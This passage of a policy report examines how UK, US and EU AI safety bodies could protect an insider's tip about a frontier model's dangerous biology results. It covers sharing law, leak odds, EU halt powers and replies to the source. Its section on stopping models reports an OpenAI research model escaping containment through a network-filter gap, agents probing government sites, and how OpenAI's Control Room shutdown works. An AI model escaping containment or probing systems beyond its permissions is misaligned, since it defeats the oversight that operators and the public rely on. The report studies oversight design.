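1. State the purpose, such as deciding whether to demand Company A's biological test results. The recipient should need permission to use the information for anything else.
2. Send the minimum content that the recipient needs for that purpose.
3. Remove identifying detail, and check whether the remaining facts would shorten the company's list of suspects.
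4. Forbid the recipient to pass the information on without the sender's written agreement.
5. Record who sent what to whom, when, and under which legal power. If the company later learns something it shouldn't, this record will show where to look.

Breaking these limits should carry a penalty. Under British financial law, Financial Conduct Authority staff who disclose confidential information in ways the law does not permit can go to prison for up to two years. The same restriction applies to people who receive the information from them. An AI statute could copy both rules.

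### Trade-secret and freedom-of-information law

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act (US Code, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*) also forbids federal officials to reveal confidential business information that they learn through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. The information could come from an inspection, a company's report or an insider. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs, according to PolicyRisk's *Disclosure of Confidential Information Generally*. The Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property* adds that prosecutors must prove the employee knew that a policy, regulation or law prohibited the disclosure.

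In 1979 the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation could authorise disclosures only if it rested on a power that Congress had granted. An informal understanding between CAISSI and AISI would therefore probably not give CAISSI the legal authority to send Company A's secrets to London. Congress could remove the doubt by writing a gateway for such disclosures into the bill that would put CAISSI into law.

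The Freedom of Information Act creates the opposite problem, because anyone, including Company A, can ask a federal agency for its records. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". In 2019 the Supreme Court overturned the test that courts had used for more than 40 years to decide whether information was confidential. According to Mondaq's *Department of Justice issues new guidance on Exemption 4*, information now generally counts as confidential if its owner customarily keeps it private and the government gave no sign that it would publish the information.

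Company A's unpublished test result would probably qualify for the exemption. CAISSI's own results might not, because its staff produced them rather than obtaining them from someone else. The exemption protects the company's interests, not the source's. A different exemption covers confidential sources, but only in records compiled for law enforcement. CAISSI doesn't enforce any law, so it might have to rely on a general privacy exemption, which requires officials to weigh the engineer's privacy against the public's interest in the record.

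In Britain, anyone can ask the Cabinet Office for its records about Company A. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 has exemptions for personal data, information given in confidence and commercial interests. But if officials replied that they were withholding a tip, the company would know they had one. The Act often lets them refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. They should give that answer about every developer, because a company could otherwise infer that there was a tip by comparing its reply with a competitor's.

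Article 78 of the EU AI Act is closer to an information-sharing gateway designed for AI. It requires authorities to protect trade secrets and the effectiveness of investigations, to request only strictly necessary data, and to delete the data when they no longer need it. If a member state's authority gives the Commission information in confidence, the Commission must consult that authority before disclosing it, but the authority cannot veto the disclosure.

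Britain would get less from Article 78 than a member state would. The duty to consult covers only authorities designated under the AI Act, so AISI would have to get a written promise to consult it. The Commission may send confidential information to "regulatory authorities" outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. AISI is not a regulator, so even with an arrangement, the Commission's lawyers might doubt that it qualifies, as they would not with a British AI regulator.

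### The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure

In June 2024, researchers proposed a single American office to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw often tell those who can fix it before telling the public. In their design, "finders" such as companies, outside testers and insiders would report to a coordinator, who would sort the reports and send the important ones to "defenders", mainly government agencies with expertise in the relevant danger.

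The researchers identified four gaps in the American system. Tests for dangerous capabilities were unreliable, and companies and insiders had reasons to stay silent. No office had the job of passing reports to the right agencies, and nobody was clearly responsible for newer risks, such as a model that deceives its developer. They estimated that a coordinator with 15 staff could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year for $8 million, four-fifths of CAISI's present budget.

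People with AI expertise would read insiders' reports, since staff on the government's existing hotlines usually lack it. Reports would leave out a model's architecture, training data and training methods, because defenders seldom need this information and it could be useful to a thief. The coordinator could also withhold testers' names.

Other parts of the design would be dangerous for a source. The coordinator would send each report to a whole working group, perhaps through a mailing list, and the groups could include private companies. Sharing this widely is efficient for a flaw in a public model, but a message about Company A's unpublished result could soon reach someone who knows one of the eight people who saw it. The design also leaves open how the United States should share reports with other countries.

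Nobody has built this coordinator. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that required companies to report some test results. California and the EU have since created their own reporting duties, and the largest developers agreed in 2025 to exchange some information about threats through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in May that it was restarting a group on chemical and biological security. Its members will exchange methods for testing models. Any organisation with relevant technical skills may apply to the consortium that runs the group, so the group would be a poor place to discuss a tip about one of its members.

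In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called for a dedicated organisation to close the information-sharing gap in frontier AI. A month later, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new American process for advanced AI. Many details of that process remain confidential, so an insider cannot find out whether it includes a way to share tips.

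### How securities and drug regulators share secrets

Securities regulators have the most developed agreement, because fraudsters often move money across borders. The *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) has more than 120 signatories. A regulator requesting information describes the facts, the purpose and any special precautions. It may use the information for that purpose and closely related enforcement, but needs the supplying regulator's consent for any other use. If a court orders it to hand over the information, it must notify the supplying regulator before complying and claim any available legal exemption.

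IOSCO's memorandum for securities regulators isn't legally binding, but IOSCO checks each applicant's laws before letting it sign, and can expel a member that stops cooperating. Regulators that sign can't refuse to help just because the conduct would be legal in their own country. An AI agreement would need the same rule, since leaving out a test result might break the law in California but not in Britain.

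Regulators also promise to make reasonable efforts to send one another useful information without being asked, which is how they would share most tips. They must keep this information confidential, but the memorandum defines its permitted uses in terms of the request for it. An AI agreement should separately state the limits on using unrequested tips.

In 2017 IOSCO approved a stronger version. According to *IOSCO EMMOU*, a page from Hong Kong's securities regulator, signatories can also obtain telephone and internet records for one another and compel people to attend interviews. AISI has neither power, so it could request such help but not provide it.

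Drug regulators rely more on agreements between particular partners. The FDA and the European Union have exchanged confidential information since 2003, but for years the FDA removed trade secrets from inspection reports before sending them. A 2012 law let the FDA share trade secrets with a foreign government if it first certified that the government could protect them and obtained a written agreement. The FDA and the EU signed a commitment under this law in August 2017, which allowed European regulators to receive full inspection reports.

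The FDA's approach is a better starting point for AI. Only a few governments have both a frontier developer and people who can test its models, so they don't need an agreement with more than 120 members like IOSCO's. They could copy IOSCO's terms into agreements between pairs of countries, and certify each other's computer security as the FDA does. Regulators have long used both systems, which is good evidence that they can exchange secrets routinely. It is weaker evidence that they can safely share tips, because they mostly exchange company records, which seldom narrow the source down to one of eight employees.

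### The international network of AI institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Its members planned to share research and test results "as appropriate", but their mission statement contains no confidentiality terms and does not require them to share anything.

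MSP Channel's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that governments meeting in Seoul in May 2024 originally also wanted the network to monitor AI harms and safety incidents. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a narrower focus on the science of measuring and testing AI. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul again and completed their first guide for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

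An institute cannot safely share a confidential tip with the network. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by whether it contains a company's secrets and whether a leak would help a rival or an attacker. Testing standards and software can go to every member. Results from an unreleased model and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies should not go to the network for now, though institutes might share them with a trusted ally. Thurnherr warns that a company whose secrets leak may stop giving information to its own country's institute. The case against sharing the Company A tip with the network is stronger, because the tip concerns an unreleased model and could also expose a person.

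After a case is over, AISI could use the network to share what it learned. For example, if it found that Company A's testers had missed a danger because they gave the model too little computing time, it could warn the other members about this mistake without naming the company. The Canadian institute's contribution to the Seoul meeting recommends a similar approach, "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their methods but withhold hazardous details.

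AISI and its American counterpart also have their own agreement, from 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that they agreed to share information, test models together and consider exchanging staff. It predicts that institutes will want to tell each other, for example, when a company plans to start training a model. The 2024 agreement would be a natural starting point for one on tips, but joint testing alone would not require either institute to protect a source.

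### Delay, leaks and political interference

Governments have suffered both from sharing too little information and from sharing too much. The CIA learned by March 2000 that a suspected al-Qaeda member, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI did not find out until late August 2001, less than three weeks before he helped hijack an aircraft in the September 11 attacks. After the attacks, the American government gave many more people access to its networks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, used one of those networks to copy about 250,000 diplomatic cables, most of which had nothing to do with her work.

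A rough calculation shows how quickly the risk of a leak grows. Suppose each person who reads a tip has a 2% chance of letting it slip, independently of the others. If AISI told four people at one other institute, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8%:

**1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 0.08**

If each person who reads the tip has a 2% chance of leaking it, and four people at each of the network's ten members read it, the chance of a leak is 55%. The 2% is a guess, but at any plausible figure it is much safer to tell one authority that can act than ten that can't. An urgent tip should therefore go quickly to very few people. Officials can prepare for this by exchanging their intake officers' names and phone numbers in advance.

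Political interference is harder to estimate. In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped an investigation into arms sales to Saudi Arabia by BAE Systems, the country's largest arms maker. Saudi officials had threatened to stop cooperating on counter-terrorism, and Prime Minister Tony Blair had pressed the Attorney General to consider the damage to national security. The House of Lords later ruled that the decision was lawful. Ministers can have serious reasons to step in, and they could easily find some in a case involving a leading AI company. They should have to give those reasons in writing and should not be able to change the technical finding.

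The risk is greater when the recipient reports to officials who deal with the company. According to the report relayed by Reuters, the three senior CAISSI officials due to move to the White House will answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Kratsios used to work for Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. None of this is evidence that anyone would pass a tip to a company. But White House officials may be negotiating with the company's executives the same week they learn of the tip, and an unguarded question could reveal it.

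Before sending anything to such a recipient, AISI should assume that the company will learn of it within a day. If that would expose the source, AISI should send only a finding from its own tests, or choose another authority. It should risk exposing the source without their consent only under the emergency exception for threats to life.

### A British institute and an American company

Suppose the engineer works in California, where Company A is based, and has written to AISI. AISI should immediately explain that forwarding the tip will probably not give the engineer protection under SB 53, which covers employees who report to the Attorney General or a federal authority themselves. The engineer may want to send the same message to the Attorney General. Doing so could also make the federal trade-secret immunity apply.

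AISI doesn't need to share the tip on day four, because the EU's AI Office can send developers the general request for test results without knowing about the tip. If AISI needs a second biologist to rate the unnamed models' answers, it can ask the UK Health Security Agency for one.

By day seven AISI's own test has produced worrying answers, and it has a finding that does not depend on the screenshots. AISI tested a model that Company A had lent it, so it must check whether its agreement with the company allows it to tell anyone else. Future agreements should let AISI report a serious danger to named authorities without the company's consent. If the agreement permits it and the engineer accepts the remaining risk, AISI could send this note to one named official at the AI Office and one at the Attorney General's office:

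> Our tests of Company A's next model produced dangerous biological answers in two of five runs. We do not know how much these answers would help a beginner. The model is due for public release in three days. Please consider demanding the results of the company's own biological tests since June. Use this note only for that purpose, do not pass it on without our written agreement, and delete it when your case closes.

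The note reveals nothing about the engineer, the screenshots or the internal name of the test. The AI Office could use the note to justify a short deadline, and the Attorney General could compare the company's answer with its safety report.

AISI has no reason yet to tell the police or the intelligence services, because nobody is known to have misused or stolen the model. It should also withhold the note from CAISI while two other authorities can act. If neither will, CAISI may be the best way to reach American officials who could persuade the company to wait, and AISI could send CAISI the same finding.

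AISI needs to brief the Prime Minister's office only if it wants someone there to call Company A's chief executive. The briefing should contain only the test result, the release date and the request to make, so that the caller cannot accidentally reveal that there was a tip.

AISI should ask both recipients, the AI Office and California, to reply by the end of day eight. Otherwise each might assume the other was dealing with the company, and the model would go on sale without either having written to the company.

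## Acting on the findings and answering the source

By day ten the review panel has the specialists' test results and whatever Company A, the AI Office and California have sent. It must decide before the release what those findings justify. Four outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Example at Company A | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Unfounded | The company's logs explain the bad result, and a test of the release version is clean | Close the file and end any restriction |
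| Unproven | Officials got dangerous answers themselves but can't find the company's result | Set a date for the next decision, keep asking for records, and consider an interim measure |
| Confirmed but contained | The result is real, and the company has postponed the release and limited staff access | Request changes and check that the company makes them |
| Confirmed and urgent | The result is real, and the company will release the model today | Halt the release or internal deployment, and warn agencies that can limit the harm |

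An interim measure is a temporary restriction that officials impose before they finish investigating. They should count a danger as contained only after seeing evidence beyond the company's promise, such as an access log showing that most staff can no longer use the model without its filters.

A public notice helps when people can protect themselves, for example by changing a stolen password. A notice before Company A releases its model would do little good, and would-be attackers would learn from it which model to try. If the company releases the model anyway, officials may have to warn the public, but they should leave out the dangerous questions and anything that came from the engineer.

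### Article 93 of the AI Act

Of the three main AI bodies, only the EU's AI Office has a legal route to a halt. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a company to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documents, copyright and the company's representative in the EU
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level
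- restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it

AISI's finding of dangerous answers in two of five runs would not be enough for the Commission to demand risk reduction, because that demand must be based on an evaluation under Article 92. Article 93 sets no comparable test for restricting sales, so the courts will probably have to decide how much evidence the Commission needs to do that. Both measures are called requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one.

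The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with Company A first. If the company offered to keep its filters on and repeat the test before release, the European Commission could make those commitments binding and declare that it had no further grounds for action. That would probably be the quickest solution. Under its July regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings if a company breaks binding commitments or if misleading information led the Commission to close the case.

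A company normally has a right to reply before the Commission restricts its model. A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by Springlex, gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 EU law on product checks. That law gives companies at least ten working days to reply, which is longer than Company A's whole timetable. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

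The July regulation also allows the Commission to impose interim measures, including blocking a release, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement (evidence that would establish a breach unless the company rebutted it), so a danger that breaks no rule would not qualify.

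The technology industry disputes this power. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) argued that the draft went beyond the AI Act and gave companies no right to be heard. It also warned that such measures could disrupt businesses that build on a model and might not work for open-source models. The objection about legal authority is partly persuasive, because the two provisions on which the regulation is based cover evaluations and fines and don't mention interim measures. The Commission kept the power in the final text and did not add an explicit right to be heard or a time limit on the measures. It had not publicly used the power by early December, so no court has tested it.

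Neither route is ideal for internal deployment. Restricting sales doesn't stop Company A's own staff from using the model, so the Commission would have to demand risk reduction or argue that an interim measure can cover internal use. The AI Office also lacks full powers until August 2027 over models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land.

### How quickly a company can stop a model

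On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in its network filters and asked an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff needed roughly 150 more minutes to end the run by hand.

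In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a maximum delay of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring software sends Control Room the job's number. When that job next requests output from the model, the system checks its permission and refuses. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all the requests it controls.

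OpenAI has also stopped work on a much larger scale. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models the company planned to release. After the September escape, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. According to TechSpot, this pause covered training, evaluations and any runs in which those models used tools.

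Restarting took much longer than stopping. OpenAI had to check its research jobs one by one, and on 18 August many jobs involving its new Astra model were still waiting. The company reported "great cost and delays" from the stricter security. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, and a government order to halt research should likewise exempt that work. Otherwise the order could stop the tests that would show whether the company had fixed the problem.

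These cases show that a company can stop its own research quickly when it wants to, but they are weak evidence about a stop ordered by a government. The 35 seconds begin when OpenAI decides to act, whereas officials would first need evidence, legal approval and someone at the company to receive the order. Control Room covers research, and OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down its public services. The company might also go to court instead of obeying, and officials would need access to logs to confirm that it had stopped.

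OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a model that reaches its highest risk level is voluntary, as Fortune (2026) points out. The American government is also unlikely to order a halt soon. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes President Trump as saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Two Italian cases provide better evidence about government orders. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. In January 2025, the authority gave a similar order to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which had told it that European law did not apply to the company. DeepSeek had already published its model's weights, so people in Italy could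 still run copies. An order works best against a company that wants to keep doing business in the country and still controls the model.

### If Company A's result is confirmed

If Company A's answer to the general request lists the test in the screenshots, with the same score and no later run, officials should ask the company to postpone the release, repeat the test on the release version, correct its safety report, and limit access to the model to staff who need it for safety work. They should make these requests without mentioning the tip.

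If Company A agreed to these steps and officials could verify them, the danger would be contained. If it refused, the AI Office could order an interim measure, using the company's own record as evidence of a breach. AISI could only repeat its request and ask the Prime Minister's office to call the chief executive.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. That is a good reason to require a minister's approval for a long halt, but waiting for approval could defeat the purpose of a five-day emergency order. Parliament could let the head of a new British regulator sign the five-day order and require a minister's approval for anything longer.

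### If it is refuted

The company's logs might instead show that the worrying result came from an early version of the model in June, and that two August tests of the release version were clean. The dangerous answers in AISI's own test could also have come from the June version, if that was the one Company A lent it. Officials should repeat their test on the release version before accepting this explanation.

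If the repeat test finds no problem, officials should let the release go ahead and close the file. They could still ask Company A to mention the June result in its safety report and explain why it no longer applies. The engineer was right about the score but wrong about what it meant, and the file should describe this as an honest mistake. If the engineer writes again next year, officials who see a note about a "false tip" could unfairly ignore a good one.

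### If it is still unresolved

Company A might leave the result off its list and promise to send the raw logs in five days. The claim would then have about a 50% chance of being true, by the earlier estimate. The panel would have to weigh the harm from a short delay against the harm from a mistaken release.

When the panel decided to check the tip, it estimated the avoidable harm at $500,000, not counting deaths. A delay costs much more than a check, so the panel now has to include them. Suppose an attack would kill 1,000 people and do $1 billion of damage. American transport officials value a prevented death at about $13 million, so the total harm would be $14 billion. If releasing the model creates a one-in-1,000 chance of such an attack, the expected harm is $14 million. If acting before the release could prevent half of that harm, the avoidable harm is $7 million.

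Suppose also that a five-day delay has an 80% chance of settling the question and leading to any necessary repair. Most customers would wait, so each day costs the company and its customers $200,000. The expected benefit and the cost are:

**Benefit: 0.5 × 0.8 × $7 million = $2.8 million**

**Cost: 5 × $200,000 = $1 million**

On these assumptions the delay is worthwhile, and it would be at any probability above about 18%. But if the chance of an attack were one in 10,000, the benefit would fall to $280,000, which is less than the delay would cost. The benefit equals the cost when the chance is about one in 2,800. Nobody can measure the chance precisely, so the specialists should concentrate on whether it is above or below that figure.

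The type of release also matters. If Company A plans to publish the weights, a mistake would be permanent, so the panel should favour a delay even if the expected harms of delaying and releasing are close. If customers will use the model on the company's servers, officials could let the release go ahead on the condition that the company blocks all advanced biological questions until the logs arrive. This would do much less harm than a delay, provided the filters work.

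OpenAI already uses a similar rule for uncertain cases. When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing one research job is cheap, however, and an AI safety body needs stronger safeguards before it stops a product:

1. On day nine, officials send Company A their grounds and give it 24 hours to reply. The grounds are AISI's own test and the missing logs, not the tip.
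2. The order lasts five days and then ends automatically. Officials can renew it once, if they have new evidence or the company has withheld records.
3. The company can appeal immediately to a judge, who must rule within 48 hours. The order stays in force until then.
4. Officials lift the order early if the logs explain the result and a test of the release version is clean.

The judge may want to know why officials examined Company A. Because the order rests on evidence that AISI produced itself, the judge can often decide the appeal without seeing the tip. If the judge does need to see it, no one else should, and the company should receive a summary that the intake officer has checked for clues to the source's identity.

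The conditions for ending a longer halt should be similarly clear. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI admits that such documents can't yet match those used in aviation or nuclear power. For Company A, the documentation could cover only the biological tests, the filters and the exact version for release.

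### What to tell the source

The EU AI Office's inbox lets anonymous sources follow the progress of their reports, according to the European Commission. In an urgent case, an AI safety body should leave messages at these points:

| When | What to tell Company A's engineer |
|---|---|
| Within 12 hours | An officer has read the tip, and when the next message will appear |
| Day two | Whether the panel will check the claim |
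| Before any risky step | What officials want to do, and how it might expose the engineer |
| Day ten | What officials concluded, as far as they can say |
| 30 days later | Whether the case is still open, and how to object |

The Directive's three-month limit for feedback is too long for the day-ten message. By then the engineer will know whether the company has released the model. If the body has said nothing, the engineer may assume it ignored the tip and call a reporter.

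Officials should not tell the engineer about a delay before the company announces it. The engineer may own shares in Company A and would have to hide the news from colleagues. Officials should also withhold the model's dangerous answers, other sources' reports, and the plans of other authorities. Messages should not name the company or the test, in case someone else sees the engineer's screen. If officials confirmed the result, they could write:

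> We checked your report and found independent evidence for its main claim. We have taken steps to reduce the danger but can't describe them yet. Please don't look for more documents. We will leave another message here in 30 days.

If the claim is refuted, the engineer needs enough explanation to understand why officials did not stop the release. Officials could say that the score was real but they are satisfied it does not apply to the release version. If the claim is unproven, they should say so plainly and not imply that the engineer was wrong.

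The source should also have a chance to object before the file closes. The NRC reconsiders an allegation if the source disputes its closing letter, but the European Commission's July regulation gives insiders no such right. It requires the Commission to hear a complainant before closing proceedings that the complaint led to, but only if the complainant is a downstream provider, a company that builds on the model. CCIA Europe opposed even this requirement. An AI safety body could give sources seven days to object, or 24 hours if a release is imminent. Even without being told the company's answer, the source might notice that officials had tested the wrong version of the model.

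### When the body does nothing

The panel should give written reasons for a decision not to act, just as it would for a halt. It should record what it knew, which actions it considered, who decided, and what new fact would reopen the case. It should also link the file to other reports about the company, because at London Capital & Finance each decision to close a file looked reasonable on its own.

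Courts offer little help to a source when an agency doesn't act on a tip. Prisoners on death row once asked the FDA to stop the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injections, and the FDA refused. In their case, the US Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress can change this by specifying by statute when an agency must act. British judges can examine whether a refusal was lawful, but they seldom replace officials' technical judgment with their own. A lawsuit could also expose an anonymous source.

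An independent inspector would be more useful. Ganz and Koch want independent fact finders to oversee investigations, with clear deadlines and a chance for whistleblowers to contribute. The inspector could read every urgent tip that the body declined to act on, plus a random sample of the rest. Sources should be able to complain using their inbox code, without giving a name. If the inspector found a serious mistake in an urgent case, the panel should have to meet again within 24 hours. The inspector should not be able to halt a release alone, because someone with less technical support than the panel could easily make a worse decision.

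Ganz and Koch also recommend regularly reporting anonymised figures on the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they took. These figures could still identify a case, because there are so few frontier developers. If the body reported that one tip had led to a delayed release, and Company A was the only developer that had postponed a model that year, the company would know that someone had tipped off the body.

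The body should therefore publish outcomes as three-year totals, merge any category with fewer than five cases into another, and leave out companies and subjects. It must also check that readers can't recover a hidden number by subtracting the published ones from the total. If there were enough cases, it could safely add the share of urgent checks that began within 72 hours. The inspector should see the complete figures.

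If the body still fails to act, the source needs someone else to tell. Grassley's bill would protect reports to members of Congress, and British workers can already go to an MP in some circumstances. Legislators can question officials in private, and in the United States a congressional committee can subpoena a company. But legislators can't quickly order a company to stop a release, and many have no secure inbox or technical staff. A legislature should name a small group of members and cleared staff to receive these tips under the same confidentiality rules as the safety body.

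In its first reply, the body should tell the engineer about this route and any legal protection the engineer might lose by using it. If the panel decides on day eight not to act, it should tell the engineer that day, while a legislator still has time to call the minister.
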